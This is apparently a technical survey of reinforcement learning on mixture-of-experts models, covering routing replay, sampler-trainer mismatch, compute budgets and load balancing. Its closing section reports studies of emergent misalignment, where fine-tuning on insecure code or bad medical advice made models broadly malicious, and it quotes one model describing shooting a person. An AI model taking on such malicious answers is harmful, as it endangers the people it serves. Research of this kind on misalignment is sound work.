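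| Starting model | Updates per batch | Method | Best average | Collapsed at step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction-tuned | 8 | GRPO | 48.84 | 120 |
| Instruction-tuned | 8 | GSPO | 66.76 | – |
| Instruction-tuned | 8 | GRPO + R3 | 68.05 | – |
| Instruction-tuned | 8 | GSPO + R3 | 69.00 | – |
| Instruction-tuned | 1 | GRPO | 62.23 | 60 |
| Instruction-tuned | 1 | GRPO + TIS | 66.24 | 105 |
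| Instruction-tuned | 1 | GRPO + R3 | 71.83 | – |
| Instruction-tuned | 1 | GRPO + TIS + R3 | 70.14 | – |
| Base | 1 | GRPO | 61.69 | 105 |
| Base | 1 | GRPO + TIS | 69.22 | – |
| Base | 1 | GRPO + R3 | 70.73 | – |
| Base | 1 | GRPO + TIS + R3 | 69.17 | – |
| Tuned on long reasoning | 4 | GSPO | 74.62 | 90 |
| Tuned on long reasoning | 4 | GRPO + R3 | 77.00 | – |

The result also held outside maths. On software tasks with up to 50 rounds of tool use, plain GRPO reached 31.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs, and collapsed around step 90. With R3, the run stayed stable and reached 38.6%. R3 also prevented a collapse on DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

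The stability result is more convincing than the differences in score. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, all six runs with plain GRPO and a trainable router collapsed between steps 40 and 120, while none of the ten runs with R3 collapsed. But each score comes from the best checkpoint of a single run, so gaps of one or two points could be noise, including the gap between GSPO and GRPO with R3 and the 1.69-point drop from adding TIS to R3 on the instruction-tuned model.

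R3 may help little when a run is already stable. *Relax* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning software, tested it on Qwen3-30B-A3B in two systems. R3 reduced the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38% in both, but the reward curves were the same with or without it.

### The Qwen team's larger experiments

Zheng, Lin and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on a model fine-tuned from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, using hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours. They generated rollouts in 8-bit precision and trained in 16-bit to make the mismatch large. They used 1,024 responses per update and varied the number of updates per batch.

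Their basic algorithm multiplies each token's contribution by the full importance ratio, capped at 5. When a batch has several updates, it also clips tokens by the staleness factor alone. The results depended on how heavily the run reused its rollouts:

| Updates per batch | Most stable method | Other results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Importance correction alone | R3 gave no gain |
| 2 | Correction, clipping and R2 | R3 did worse than R2 |
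| 4 or 8 | Correction, clipping and R3 | R2 didn't stay stable |

With one update, training collapsed without the importance correction, even when R3 was used. Dividing each response's loss by its length, as GRPO does, kept training stable but lowered the score. With two or four updates, training collapsed early when either clipping or replay was left out.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their one-update result contradicts Ma and colleagues'. They suggest that Ma and colleagues' runs were too short and their 16-bit sampler was too easy a test. The difference in precision probably matters a lot. R3 makes the experts match, but it can't undo the rounding of the sampler's weights to 8 bits. When both programs use 16 bits, an importance correction has much less mismatch left to fix.

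The two sets of results also conflict less than they appear to. On Ma and colleagues' base model, TIS alone and TIS with R3 scored almost the same, as the Qwen team would predict. The disagreement is over the instruction-tuned model, where training with TIS alone collapsed and adding R3 prevented the collapse.

Jin and colleagues compared TIS and R3 directly, also with an 8-bit sampler. They trained the released Qwen3-30B-A3B and measured its best accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems:

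| Setting | GRPO | GRPO + R3 | GRPO + TIS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 update per batch | 65.2 | 65.4 | 71.3 |
| 4 updates | 50.8 | 57.9 | 60.3 |
| 16 updates | 40.0 | 48.7 | 62.9 |
| Asynchronous | 50.7 | 53.1 | 54.8 |

TIS performed best in every setting, but the R3 runs had no importance correction for the mismatch that remains from 8-bit sampling. Jin and colleagues didn't test the combination of the two, which the Qwen team recommends for heavy reuse. Their results are a good reason not to replace importance correction with R3, but they don't rule out a benefit from using both.

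### Does replay train the wrong model?

The main objection to replay is that it trains the model with routing that can differ from what it will use when deployed. Suppose the sampler sent a token to experts 3 and 1, but after a few updates the router selects 3 and 4. Replay still trains experts 3 and 1 on that token, so neither expert 4 nor its router score gets any gradient from it. The deployed model uses its own router's selections and sends such tokens to expert 4.

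Zheng, Lin and colleagues describe this as a bias in the policy being trained. R2 has no such bias in the first update on each batch, because the recorded experts are the ones the trainer currently selects, whereas R3 can have it from the start. They suggest this is why R2 performs better than R3 with two updates per batch, where half of the updates are unbiased, but worse with more.

Jin and colleagues prove that replay can change the gradient, but the proof doesn't show by how much. Dong and colleagues give an upper limit:

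$$\lVert \text{change in gradient} \rVert \le 2M \times D$$

Here $M$ is the largest gradient a token can produce under any route, and $D$ is the distance between the replayed routes and the router's current ones. For a fixed choice of experts, $D$ is 0 if the two routes are identical and 1 if they differ at all, so a single swapped expert counts as much as a completely different route. The limit is therefore too loose to show whether the bias matters in practice.

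One reply to the objection is that Dong and colleagues' own measurements suggest replay changes few expert choices. At the end of a run with R2 and two updates per batch, the replayed and current experts matched exactly in 88.8% of cases, counting each token in each layer as one case. In nearly all the others, one expert out of eight differed, so replay changed only about 1.4% of individual expert choices.

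Each new batch also tests whether training on old routes has harmed the model, because the sampler routes freely when it generates rollouts. If the model had become worse under its own routing, the reward should fall. For R3, the sampler's routes may match those used in deployment better than the trainer's do, since deployed models usually run on software similar to the sampler. This applies best to the first update, before the router has changed.

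Replay helps when the noise it removes would do more harm than the bias it adds. The Qwen team's results suggest that this is the case with heavy reuse but not with little reuse. The size of the bias probably also depends on the model. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that replay didn't consistently help a 12-layer model with one active expert per token, where any change of route replaces the expert's entire output. Yet the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), which also discusses routing to a single expert, calls replaying the sampler's routes the most important MoE-specific change for stability.

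### Alternatives to fixed routes

Zhang, Wu and colleagues' own method lets the router choose freely and gives less weight to tokens whose routing has changed. It uses the router-shift ratio $\gamma$, which is 1 when the router's probabilities for the old experts haven't moved. The method multiplies each token's staleness ratio $w$ by $\gamma$, with a floor of 0.8:

$$\tilde{w} = w \times \max(\gamma,\, 0.8)$$

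A token with $w = 1.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ gets an adjusted ratio of 0.99. The calculation treats $\gamma$ as a constant. When Zhang, Wu and colleagues let gradients flow through $\gamma$ on their small model, training collapsed early.

This weighting can be combined with GMPO, an algorithm similar to GSPO that clips tokens before averaging their ratios. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, adding the weighting to GMPO raised the average score over three seeds from 76.4 to 77.1 on maths and from 82.5 to 85.2 on code. Plain GRPO scored 71.5 on maths and 70.7 on code, below the model's scores before training. The weighting reduced training throughput by 20.8%, which is a large slowdown for the small gain on maths.

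Jin and colleagues instead drop whole responses. Their method, Router Drift Control, compares how often the sampler and trainer used each expert over a response and discards the 8% of responses with the largest differences. It ranks responses only against others of similar length. Combined with TIS, it raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 62.9 to 67.2 with 16 updates per batch and from 54.8 to 59.6 in asynchronous training. With one update per batch, the gain was about one point.

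The score compares totals, so it can miss changes that cancel out. If one token moves from expert 1 to expert 4 and another moves from expert 4 to expert 1, the totals stay the same. Still, the method is easy to add to a run that already records the sampler's experts.

Dong and colleagues keep replay but try to make the replayed routes less stale. Their method, PR² (predictive routing replay), adds a small matrix $W_p$ to each router. When the old model records its routes, it chooses experts from

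$$\operatorname{softmax}(h W_r + h W_p)$$

where $h$ is the token's vector and $W_r$ is the ordinary router matrix, here written so that the vector comes first. $W_p$ starts at zero, so the first routes are the same as R2's. During later updates, the trainer adjusts $W_p$ to bring these predictions closer to the current router's choices. The training pass uses the predicted experts but ignores $W_p$ when computing their gate weights.

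On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, PR² beat R2's average score across four maths benchmarks by 8 to 13 points. This gain is surprisingly large, since exact agreement between replayed and current experts rose only from 88.8% to about 91.5% with two updates per batch. The gains were much smaller on Moonlight (1.2 to 3.4 points) and OLMoE (under one point).

A fairer guide to its value may be the comparison with R3. Dong and colleagues applied the same prediction to the sampler's routes and averaged the results over three seeds:

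| Updates per batch | R2 | R3 | R3 with prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 37.6 | 42.1 | 44.7 |
| 4 | 33.2 | 42.7 | 46.0 |
| 8 | 33.7 | 37.8 | 40.0 |

Adding prediction improved R3 by 2 to 3.5 points. In these experiments, R3 beat R2 with only two updates per batch, contrary to the Qwen team's result. The extra matrices need little computation, but using them with R3 requires changing the routers in both the sampler and the trainer.

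### More precise arithmetic

Another approach is to make the sampler and trainer agree more closely. The simplest step is to generate rollouts in 16-bit precision instead of 8-bit, though this is slower and uses more memory.

Switching from BF16 to FP16 can also help. Both are 16-bit formats, but FP16 is about eight times finer for numbers of the same size, and Ma and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues (2025) as reporting that it resolves the mismatch. However, FP16 can't represent numbers above 65,504 and rounds very small ones to zero, so trainers usually scale the loss to keep gradients within range. *Relax* supports FP16 training to address the mismatch.

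Some developers have gone further and written GPU code that gives bit-for-bit identical results in both programs, so both also select the same experts. But Zheng, Lin and colleagues note that operators often turn off this kind of code in the sampler because it reduces throughput.

### What developers of open models use

Developers haven't settled on a single method. Alibaba's Qwen team used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models and said that it removed the need for replay. Five months later, in a larger study that used token-level clipping, the team treated replay as essential for reused rollouts. The team left clipping whole responses, as GSPO does, for future work, so the study doesn't show whether GSPO would also have needed replay.

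Moonshot's approach is closer to IcePop. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the model's technical report, describes a masking rule that ignores any token whose log-ratio falls outside a fixed interval, regardless of whether the response scored above or below average. Ordinary clipping takes the score into account. If a token in an above-average response has a ratio of 0.5, ordinary clipping keeps it because the update would bring its probability back up, but Moonshot's rule can drop it. The team also adds a penalty on the squared log-ratio, and found the masking rule essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls.

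MiniMax computed the output layer of MiniMax-M1 in 32 bits to reduce the mismatch, according to Ma and colleagues. MiniMax's CISPO algorithm limits how much weight an extreme token can have but never drops the token's gradient entirely. Zheng, Lin and colleagues suspect that this could be unstable because their own runs with reused rollouts collapsed without clipping, but they didn't test CISPO.

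### Choosing a method

The Qwen team found that stable runs reached similar peak performance whether they made one update per batch or several. Reusing rollouts can therefore save time, but there is little reason to expect it to produce a better model. A first run should make few updates per batch and add reuse only if training is too slow.

**With one update per batch,** capped importance correction is the best starting point. Ma and colleagues and Jin and colleagues used a cap of 2 in their tests, and the Qwen team used 5. GSPO and R2 have no effect in this setting. R3 is worth adding if the mismatch starts high or keeps rising, especially on a model that has already had a lot of fine-tuning.

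**With two updates,** the run also needs clipping and some form of replay. The evidence is divided between R2 and R3. R2 is easier to set up because the sampler doesn't have to return which experts it used, but R3 is more convenient if the software already supports it.

**With four or more updates, or in asynchronous training,** the evidence best supports R3 with both importance correction and clipping. GSPO's clipping is a reasonable alternative to clipping individual tokens. In *Stale but Stable*, GSPO with R3 scored 34.0 at a lag of 1 between sampler and trainer, and 33.1 at a lag of 8. If the run is still unstable, Router Drift Control is simpler to try than PR².

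The learning rate should usually fall as the number of updates rises. Ma and colleagues used 3 × 10⁻⁶ for one update and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for eight. Jin and colleagues kept it at 3 × 10⁻⁶ even with 16 updates, which may partly explain why their scores fell so sharply with reuse.

### When a run fails

The first step is to return to a checkpoint from before the KL divergence began to rise, since later ones may already be damaged. What to change next depends on which factor of the importance ratio went wrong.

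If the mismatch was high before the first update on a batch, the most informative test is a short run with a 16-bit sampler. If that fixes the problem, the team can keep the 16-bit sampler or return to 8 bits with a stronger correction. Using a 32-bit output layer is another change that adds little compute. The team can also check that the code multiplies by the mismatch factor, because GRPO's original formula leaves it out.

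If the mismatch is low but the staleness factor varies widely, halving the number of updates per batch is the most direct fix. Lowering the learning rate also helps, and a run that uses R2 can switch to R3.

If a run fails with R3 switched on, the replay may be broken. The experts the trainer uses should match the recorded ones for every token in every layer. Any difference suggests that the routes are misaligned with the tokens, perhaps because the software split the text into tokens differently or lost the routes for a cached prefix.

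A fix needs a trial long enough to reveal a late collapse. Several of Ma and colleagues' runs looked healthy for 100 steps before they collapsed, so 50 good steps are weak evidence that a change has worked.

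## What a reinforcement learning run costs

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, which uses existing text, reinforcement learning trains on text the model must first generate, and generating it often takes most of the time. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes teaching two Qwen3 models to reason in Cantonese, reports that generation took 86.6% of each step in the second stage of reinforcement learning. The sampler also needs memory for its own copy of the model, and the trainer has to send it new weights after every update.

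### A second copy of the model

The sampler stores no gradients or optimizer state, so its copy of the model is much smaller than the trainer's full training state. The table shows the sizes for Qwen3-235B, with the number of 80 GB GPUs in brackets. The LoRA column assumes rank 32 on attention and rank 4 on every expert, for a total of 915 million adapter parameters.

| Qwen3-235B | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
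| --- | --- | --- |
| Trainer | 3,760 GB | 485 GB |
| Sampler, 16-bit | 470 GB | 472 GB |
| Both together | 4,230 GB (53) | 957 GB (12) |
| Sent after each update | 470 GB | 1.8 GB |

The sampler's second copy of the weights adds an eighth to the memory for full fine-tuning but nearly doubles the memory for LoRA. An 8-bit sampler would halve the memory for that copy but increase the mismatch between the sampler and the trainer.

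These figures exclude activations and the sampler's key–value cache. In Qwen3-235B, the cache takes about 193 KB per token. A server with eight H100s has 170 GB left after loading the weights, which is enough for about 880,000 tokens, or 27 responses of 32,768 tokens each.

A poor layout can waste much of the GPU memory that experts take up. *FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) describes a Snowflake project that trained Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 125 billion parameters (6 billion active), to fix software. Splitting each expert across four GPUs made the sampler's software pad every piece from 160 columns to 256, so the experts took up 90 GiB per GPU. Keeping each expert whole on one GPU reduced this to 56 GiB.

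The sampler and trainer can take turns on the same GPUs, which saves hardware, but data not in use may have to move to CPU memory. With separate GPUs, they can work at the same time, but the trainer then learns from samples generated by somewhat older weights. Runs with separate GPUs tend to use more of them for sampling than for training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a split of 16 GPUs for sampling and 8 for training, and the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using two to three times as many GPUs for sampling as for training.

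Yao and He used 24 B200s for sampling and 8 for training. They fitted the trainer on one server by keeping most of the training data in its 2 TB of CPU memory and freezing parts of the model. They also replaced Adam with Muon for most weights. Muon stores one running average instead of two, which cuts the memory needed from 16 bytes per parameter to 12.

### Sending the new weights

After each update, Yao and He send about 260 GB of weights to the samplers, which takes 15 to 18 seconds. At the same speed, Qwen3-235B's 470 GB would take about half a minute. Either delay is small compared with their 22.4-minute iterations, but it would matter in a run with short responses and steps of a minute or two.

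Sparse models spend relatively more time on weight updates because the amount of data transferred grows with total parameters, while the amount of computation grows with active parameters. *When Shards Fly* (2026) reports that weight updates take about twice the share of the cycle for Qwen3-30B-A3B as for the dense Qwen3-8B. In the synchronous set-up it studies, all the GPUs wait until the last sampler has the new weights.

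The samplers also need free GPU memory to receive the new weights. Yao and He first let the samplers use 92% of GPU memory, and all six ran out at the first update because the receive buffer needed 4.83 GiB and only 3.3 GiB was free. Lowering the limit to 86% fixed the problem.

Most of the bytes in a full weight transfer are unchanged from the previous transfer. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) traces this to BF16 rounding. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart. One Adam step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, so at a typical rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, it can take about 20 steps in the same direction to change the sampler's rounded 16-bit copy of that weight.

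The trainer can therefore send only the weights that changed. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that this makes transfers 32 to 54 times smaller, and up to about 100 times smaller after compression, with no loss of accuracy. For Qwen3-235B, that would mean 9 to 15 GB per update, or perhaps 5 GB compressed. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes full-parameter reinforcement learning on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5. The compressed weight changes came to a few gigabytes per step, small enough to send through ordinary cloud storage.

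LoRA's advantage in transfer size is thus much smaller than the table suggests. It also depends on sending only the adapters. If the trainer merges them into the model and sends the merged weights, the transfer is as large as in full fine-tuning.

### Why generation uses almost every expert

At each step, the sampler adds one token to every response in its batch and has to read the weights for that step from GPU memory. If the batch holds a single response, the sampler reads only a sparse model's active weights. In a larger batch, the router picks experts separately for each token, so the sampler has to read every expert picked for at least one token.

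If routing is even and tokens choose independently, the expected share of experts that $n$ tokens use is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{E}\right)^n$$

For Qwen3-235B, which picks 8 of 128 experts, this gives:

| Tokens per step | Share of experts used | Experts used per layer | Weights read per step | Dense 22B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.25% | 8 | 44 GB | 44 GB |
| 16 | 64% | 82 | 308 GB | 44 GB |
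| 256 | over 99.99% | 128 | 470 GB | 44 GB |

At 256 tokens, the sparse model reads as many weights as a dense 235B model would. *XShare* (2026), a paper on faster MoE generation, reports that 62% of experts are in use at a batch size of 32 and 95% at 64.

The time per MoE layer rises with the number of experts in use. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) shows this in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and *BASE* (2026) reports an almost perfectly linear relation between 4 and 32 experts on three architectures. Both papers propose speeding up generation by limiting which experts a batch can use. That looks risky in reinforcement learning, because the sampler would then route tokens differently from the model being trained.

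A large enough batch would restore the sparse model's advantage, because arithmetic would then take longer than reading the weights. An H100 reads about 3.35 TB per second, so eight of them need about 18 milliseconds to read 470 GB. At peak speed, they could do the arithmetic for about 3,200 tokens in that time, one for each response in the batch. For a dense 22B model, reading and arithmetic take equal time at about 300 tokens. But 3,200 responses would have to share the 170 GB of cache, which leaves room for only about 280 tokens each. Memory will therefore be the main limit on how fast Qwen3-235B generates long responses on one such server, and much of the server's arithmetic capacity will be idle.

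Spreading each copy of the model over more GPUs frees cache space but adds communication. Yao and He replayed recorded software tasks to find the best number of GPUs per copy. With two, throughput peaked at 985 tokens per second per GPU, then fell as the cache filled. Throughput reached 1,091 with four GPUs at a higher load, but only 567 with eight at the same load. In the live run, it was about 710. Roughly a third of the sessions were waiting for a command to finish at any moment, which probably explains part of the drop.

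### Uneven load

Reinforcement learning often uses prompts from a few subjects, and developers usually switch off the balancing methods used in pretraining, so the load on the trainer's GPUs can be very uneven.

In *RoutePack*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2026) recorded the routing of two Ant Group models on maths, code, science and logic. In the larger model, which has 124 billion parameters, the busiest expert received 10.2 times the average load. Grouping experts on GPUs evened this out somewhat, but the busiest GPU still had 1.64 times the average load in the worst layer. In the smaller model, which had fewer experts per GPU, the figure was 2.35 times. Each subject had its own stable pattern of busy GPUs.

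The load also changes quickly within a step. Trainers split each batch into micro-batches to save memory, and a micro-batch may contain only a few responses. In *Harnessing Routing Foresight for Micro-step-level MoE load balancing in RL Post-training*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the total load per step barely changed during a run of Qwen3-30B-A3B, but across micro-batches the busiest GPU's load ranged from under 2.5 to nearly 5.8 times the average.

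*ReLibra* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting delay on Qwen3-235B. On one lightly loaded GPU, waiting took up 31% of the forward time for an MoE layer. Overall, uneven load made the forward pass up to 1.4 times as long as with balanced routing.

### Planning from recorded routes

In pretraining, software has to estimate from earlier batches which experts will be busy. With R3, the sampler has already recorded every expert choice, so the trainer can calculate the load of each micro-batch before running it. Three systems from 2026 use these records to plan ahead.

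Before each batch, **ReLibra** rearranges the experts across all the GPUs to even out the total load. For each micro-batch, it then copies the busiest experts to other GPUs in the same server, where the links are fast, and divides their tokens among the copies. The copies go in a single buffer that all the layers reuse and that takes at most 72 MiB per GPU. On Qwen3-235B, rearranging alone raised training throughput by 12–15%, and adding the copies brought the gain to 39–46%.

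ForeMoE, a system by Zhou and colleagues, moves and copies experts for every micro-batch. Computing the old probabilities requires no gradients, so any GPU can fetch any expert from CPU memory during that phase. During the update, an expert's gradients have to move with it, so ForeMoE moves experts only between GPUs in the same server. The median load on the busiest GPU fell from 2.9 times the average to 1.02 times when computing the old probabilities and 1.06 times during the update.

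**RoutePack** moves experts once per batch without copying them, then chooses which responses to process together so that they don't all need the same GPU at once. It also balances response lengths, because a long response slows down attention even when the experts are well balanced.

| System | Models | Hardware | Gain in training speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLibra | Qwen3-30B-A3B, GLM4.5-106B-A12B, Qwen3-235B-A22B | 64 to 160 Hopper GPUs | 1.21–1.58× over Megatron |
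| ForeMoE | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 64 H20s, with 16 or 32 for training | 1.20–1.45× over verl |
| RoutePack | Ling-3.0-Tiny, Ling-3.0-Flash | H20-3e | 1.04–1.12× over length-based packing |

RoutePack's gain for the smaller model was only 1.9% on H200s, which do arithmetic much faster. Moving experts apart means sending more tokens between GPUs, and Shen and colleagues suggest that this extra communication matters more when computation takes less time. The three sets of results aren't directly comparable because the baselines differ. Shen and colleagues had no public code for the other two systems to test against.

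These gains apply only to the training stage. If generation takes 86.6% of a step, as in the Cantonese run, and the two stages run one after the other, speeding up everything else by 1.58 times would shorten the step by only 5%. The benefit is much larger when separate samplers keep up with the trainer. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, generation overlapped completely with training, so the time saved in training shortened the whole step by the same amount.

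### What replay adds

Recording and replaying routes with R3 takes little extra time or memory. Ma and colleagues timed ten steps of Qwen3-30B-A3B with responses of up to 32,000 tokens, which took 4,820 seconds without R3 and 4,967 with it. The run with R3 processed slightly fewer tokens, so its time per token was 3.45% higher. Some of that difference could be chance, since they timed only one short run of each kind. The routes took up 2.5 GB of CPU memory per server during sampling and 1.5 GB during training.

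Recording which experts process each token takes more space as responses get longer. In Yao and He's model, the record covers ten experts in each of 48 layers and takes 960 bytes per token. A full-length response of 131,072 tokens therefore needs 126 MB, and a batch of 1,024 responses could need up to 129 GB, spread across the servers. Yao and He considered this worthwhile because, in their tests, differences in routing explained about 96% of the mismatch between sampler and trainer.

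### Published budgets

Few teams publish what their reinforcement learning cost, and the figures that exist cover different things.

| Source | Model | GPUs | Reported cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zheng, Lin and colleagues | 30B MoE | not stated | 5–6 GPU-hours per update on 1,024 responses |
| Yao and He | 125B, 6B active | 32 B200s | 22.4 minutes per iteration of about 1,024 responses |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16 | 1,223 GPU-hours, plus 775 for failed attempts |

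The second row works out to 12 GPU-hours per iteration, about twice as many as the first row, but the model is four times the size and the responses are much longer. B200s are also faster than the GPUs used in most older runs.

The formula for training arithmetic greatly underestimates these costs. The model responses in Ma and colleagues' work averaged about 10,000 tokens. If the 1,024 responses in the first row were as long, the update would need about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or eight minutes on one H100 at 40% of its peak. The reported cost is about 40 times that. Generation, waiting for the longest responses and poor use of the GPUs presumably account for the rest, so a short trial run predicts the bill better than the formula does.

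*Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, assumes that an H20 costs $2 per hour. At that rate, the successful Cantonese run on the sparse model would cost about $2,400, or $4,000 including the failed attempts. A thousand updates at the Qwen team's 5–6 GPU-hours each would cost $10,000 to $12,000. Faster GPUs usually rent for more but need fewer hours.

The Cantonese project also trained a dense 8B model. Its reinforcement learning took about 474 GPU-hours, well under half of what the sparse model needed, even though the sparse model uses fewer than half as many parameters per token. The number of active parameters was therefore a poor guide to the GPU-hours required. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training for both models together took only 283 GPU-hours.

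Reinforcement learning can take much less compute than supervised fine-tuning. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 H200 GPU-hours for a released sparse model's 40-step reinforcement learning run, compared with about 17,205 for supervised fine-tuning. The list excludes tests, retries and discarded runs. In the Cantonese project, failed attempts made up 39% of the sparse model's reinforcement learning hours, so a budget based only on successful runs is likely to be too low.

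## Does emergent misalignment carry over from dense to sparse models?

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, while a control version trained on secure code behaved normally. *Conditional misalignment*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, lists praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice as examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) also produced the effect with reinforcement learning.

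Large sparse models can also develop emergent misalignment. Whether sparsity makes it more or less likely is unknown, because the two most relevant studies suggest opposite effects and neither compares matched dense and sparse models.

GPT-4o can't serve as a dense baseline because OpenAI hasn't said whether it is dense. The clearest evidence of emergent misalignment in dense models comes from small open models. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. They also produced it using a single rank-1 LoRA adapter.

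### A case for sparsity as protection

*Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, reports that sparser models became less misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code and on unsafe medical advice. It covers three sparse models and suggests that sparsity could help contain the misalignment.

| Model | Experts chosen per token | Active parameters | Active share |
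| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 2 of 8 | 13B | 28% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 3.6B | 17% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 3.3B | 11% |

This correlation is hard to interpret because the sparser models in the table also have fewer active parameters. If smaller networks tend to resist emergent misalignment, the same correlation would appear even if sparsity had no effect. The models also come from three developers, and Mixtral is more than a year older than the others. Even a perfect ranking by sparsity would be weak evidence, because three models fall into any given order by chance one time in six.

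### Twelve open models

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) ran a much larger test and got very different results. They fine-tuned 12 open models, seven of them sparse, on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and trained a control version of each on secure code. All runs used rank-32 LoRA and one pass through the data, or about 40 updates.

Each model then completed 240 unfinished sentences three times. For "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code continued with "end the friendship", while the version trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored every completion from 0 to 10, with 10 fully aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein measured emergent misalignment as the secure version's average score minus the insecure version's. Subtracting the scores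 removes any harm caused by fine-tuning on ordinary code.

The table gives that gap for both random seeds. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. The active counts and averages are not in the published results.

| Model | Type | Total | Active | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Sparse | 671B | 37B | 3.06* | 4.42* | 3.74 |
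| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | Sparse | 671B | 37B | 1.34 | 2.29* | 1.82 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Dense | 70B | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06* | 1.53 |
| Qwen3-235B | Sparse | 235B | 22B | 1.02* | 1.21* | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | Sparse | 30B | 3.3B | 0.34 | 1.00* | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Sparse | 30B | 3.3B | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Sparse | 120B | 5.1B | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Dense | 8B | 8B | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
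| Llama-3.1-8B | Dense | 8B | 8B | 0.07 | – | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Dense | 4B | 4B | −0.28 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Dense | 70B | 70B | 0.33 | −0.37* | −0.02 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Sparse | 20B | 3.6B | −1.46 | −0.48 | −0.97 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both sparse, showed emergent misalignment on both seeds, and three other models showed it on one. The paper lists six unaffected models in its text but seven in its summary table. The seventh is Llama-3.1-8B, which showed no effect on its first seed and has no result for the second.

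The conclusion that only sparse models are reliably vulnerable would depend on one result that narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. On the first seed, the dense Llama-3.1-70B had a gap of 0.99 with a p-value of 0.051, while Qwen3-235B had a gap of 1.02 and met the threshold. Llama's average gap is larger than Qwen's.

All three models that showed the effect on one seed are base models, which were not trained as assistants. Their results may simply be noisier.

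Bad medical advice had a much wider effect. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the same 12 models on it, all 12 scored significantly worse on the sentence test, including gpt-oss-20b and both versions of Qwen3-30B. Some of that decline may not be emergent misalignment, because reckless medical advice is close to the test's questions about safety and harm. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods and is further from the training data, four of the seven sparse models and three of the five dense ones got worse, almost the same proportion.

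### Does total or active size matter?

Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the gap after training on insecure code, and 0.90 after training on medical advice. The first figure covers 13 models, including GPT-4o at an estimated 200 billion parameters. Their published averages for the same 13 models give 0.79, so their calculation must differ in some detail. They counted total parameters, reasoning that the whole parameter space may influence what emerges in fine-tuning.

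That choice matters a great deal here. By total parameters, the largest models are the two DeepSeek versions. By active parameters, they are the two dense 70B Llama models, one of which showed the effect on a single seed and the other on neither. Recalculating the correlation for the 12 open models gives:

| Models included | Total parameters | Active parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 12 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
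| All 12, sizes on a log scale | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Without the two DeepSeek models | 0.51 | 0.43 |

Total parameter count looks like a better predictor of emergent misalignment than active parameter count, but only when the two DeepSeek models are included, and those are two versions of one model. If total size is what matters, that would be unwelcome for anyone running small studies, because a sparse model would be as risky as a dense model of the same total size, which takes much more compute.

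Schreiber and Goldstein also propose a size threshold, since consistent misalignment appeared only above 200 billion parameters. Turner and colleagues found misalignment in models with 0.5 billion parameters, which is evidence against a general threshold. There may be a threshold only for insecure code, which seems to be a weak trigger in open models.

### Models that answer everything in code

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) gives further evidence that large sparse models are vulnerable, and a reason to be careful with the DeepSeek result. Costa and Vicente fine-tuned two sparse Qwen models and two OpenAI models on the same insecure and secure code. GPT-4o then scored the models' answers to eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence.

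| Model | Alignment: original | Secure | Insecure | Coherence: original | Secure | Insecure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 99.2 | 95.5 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 98.8 | 45.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 96.7 | 76.7 | 42.5 |

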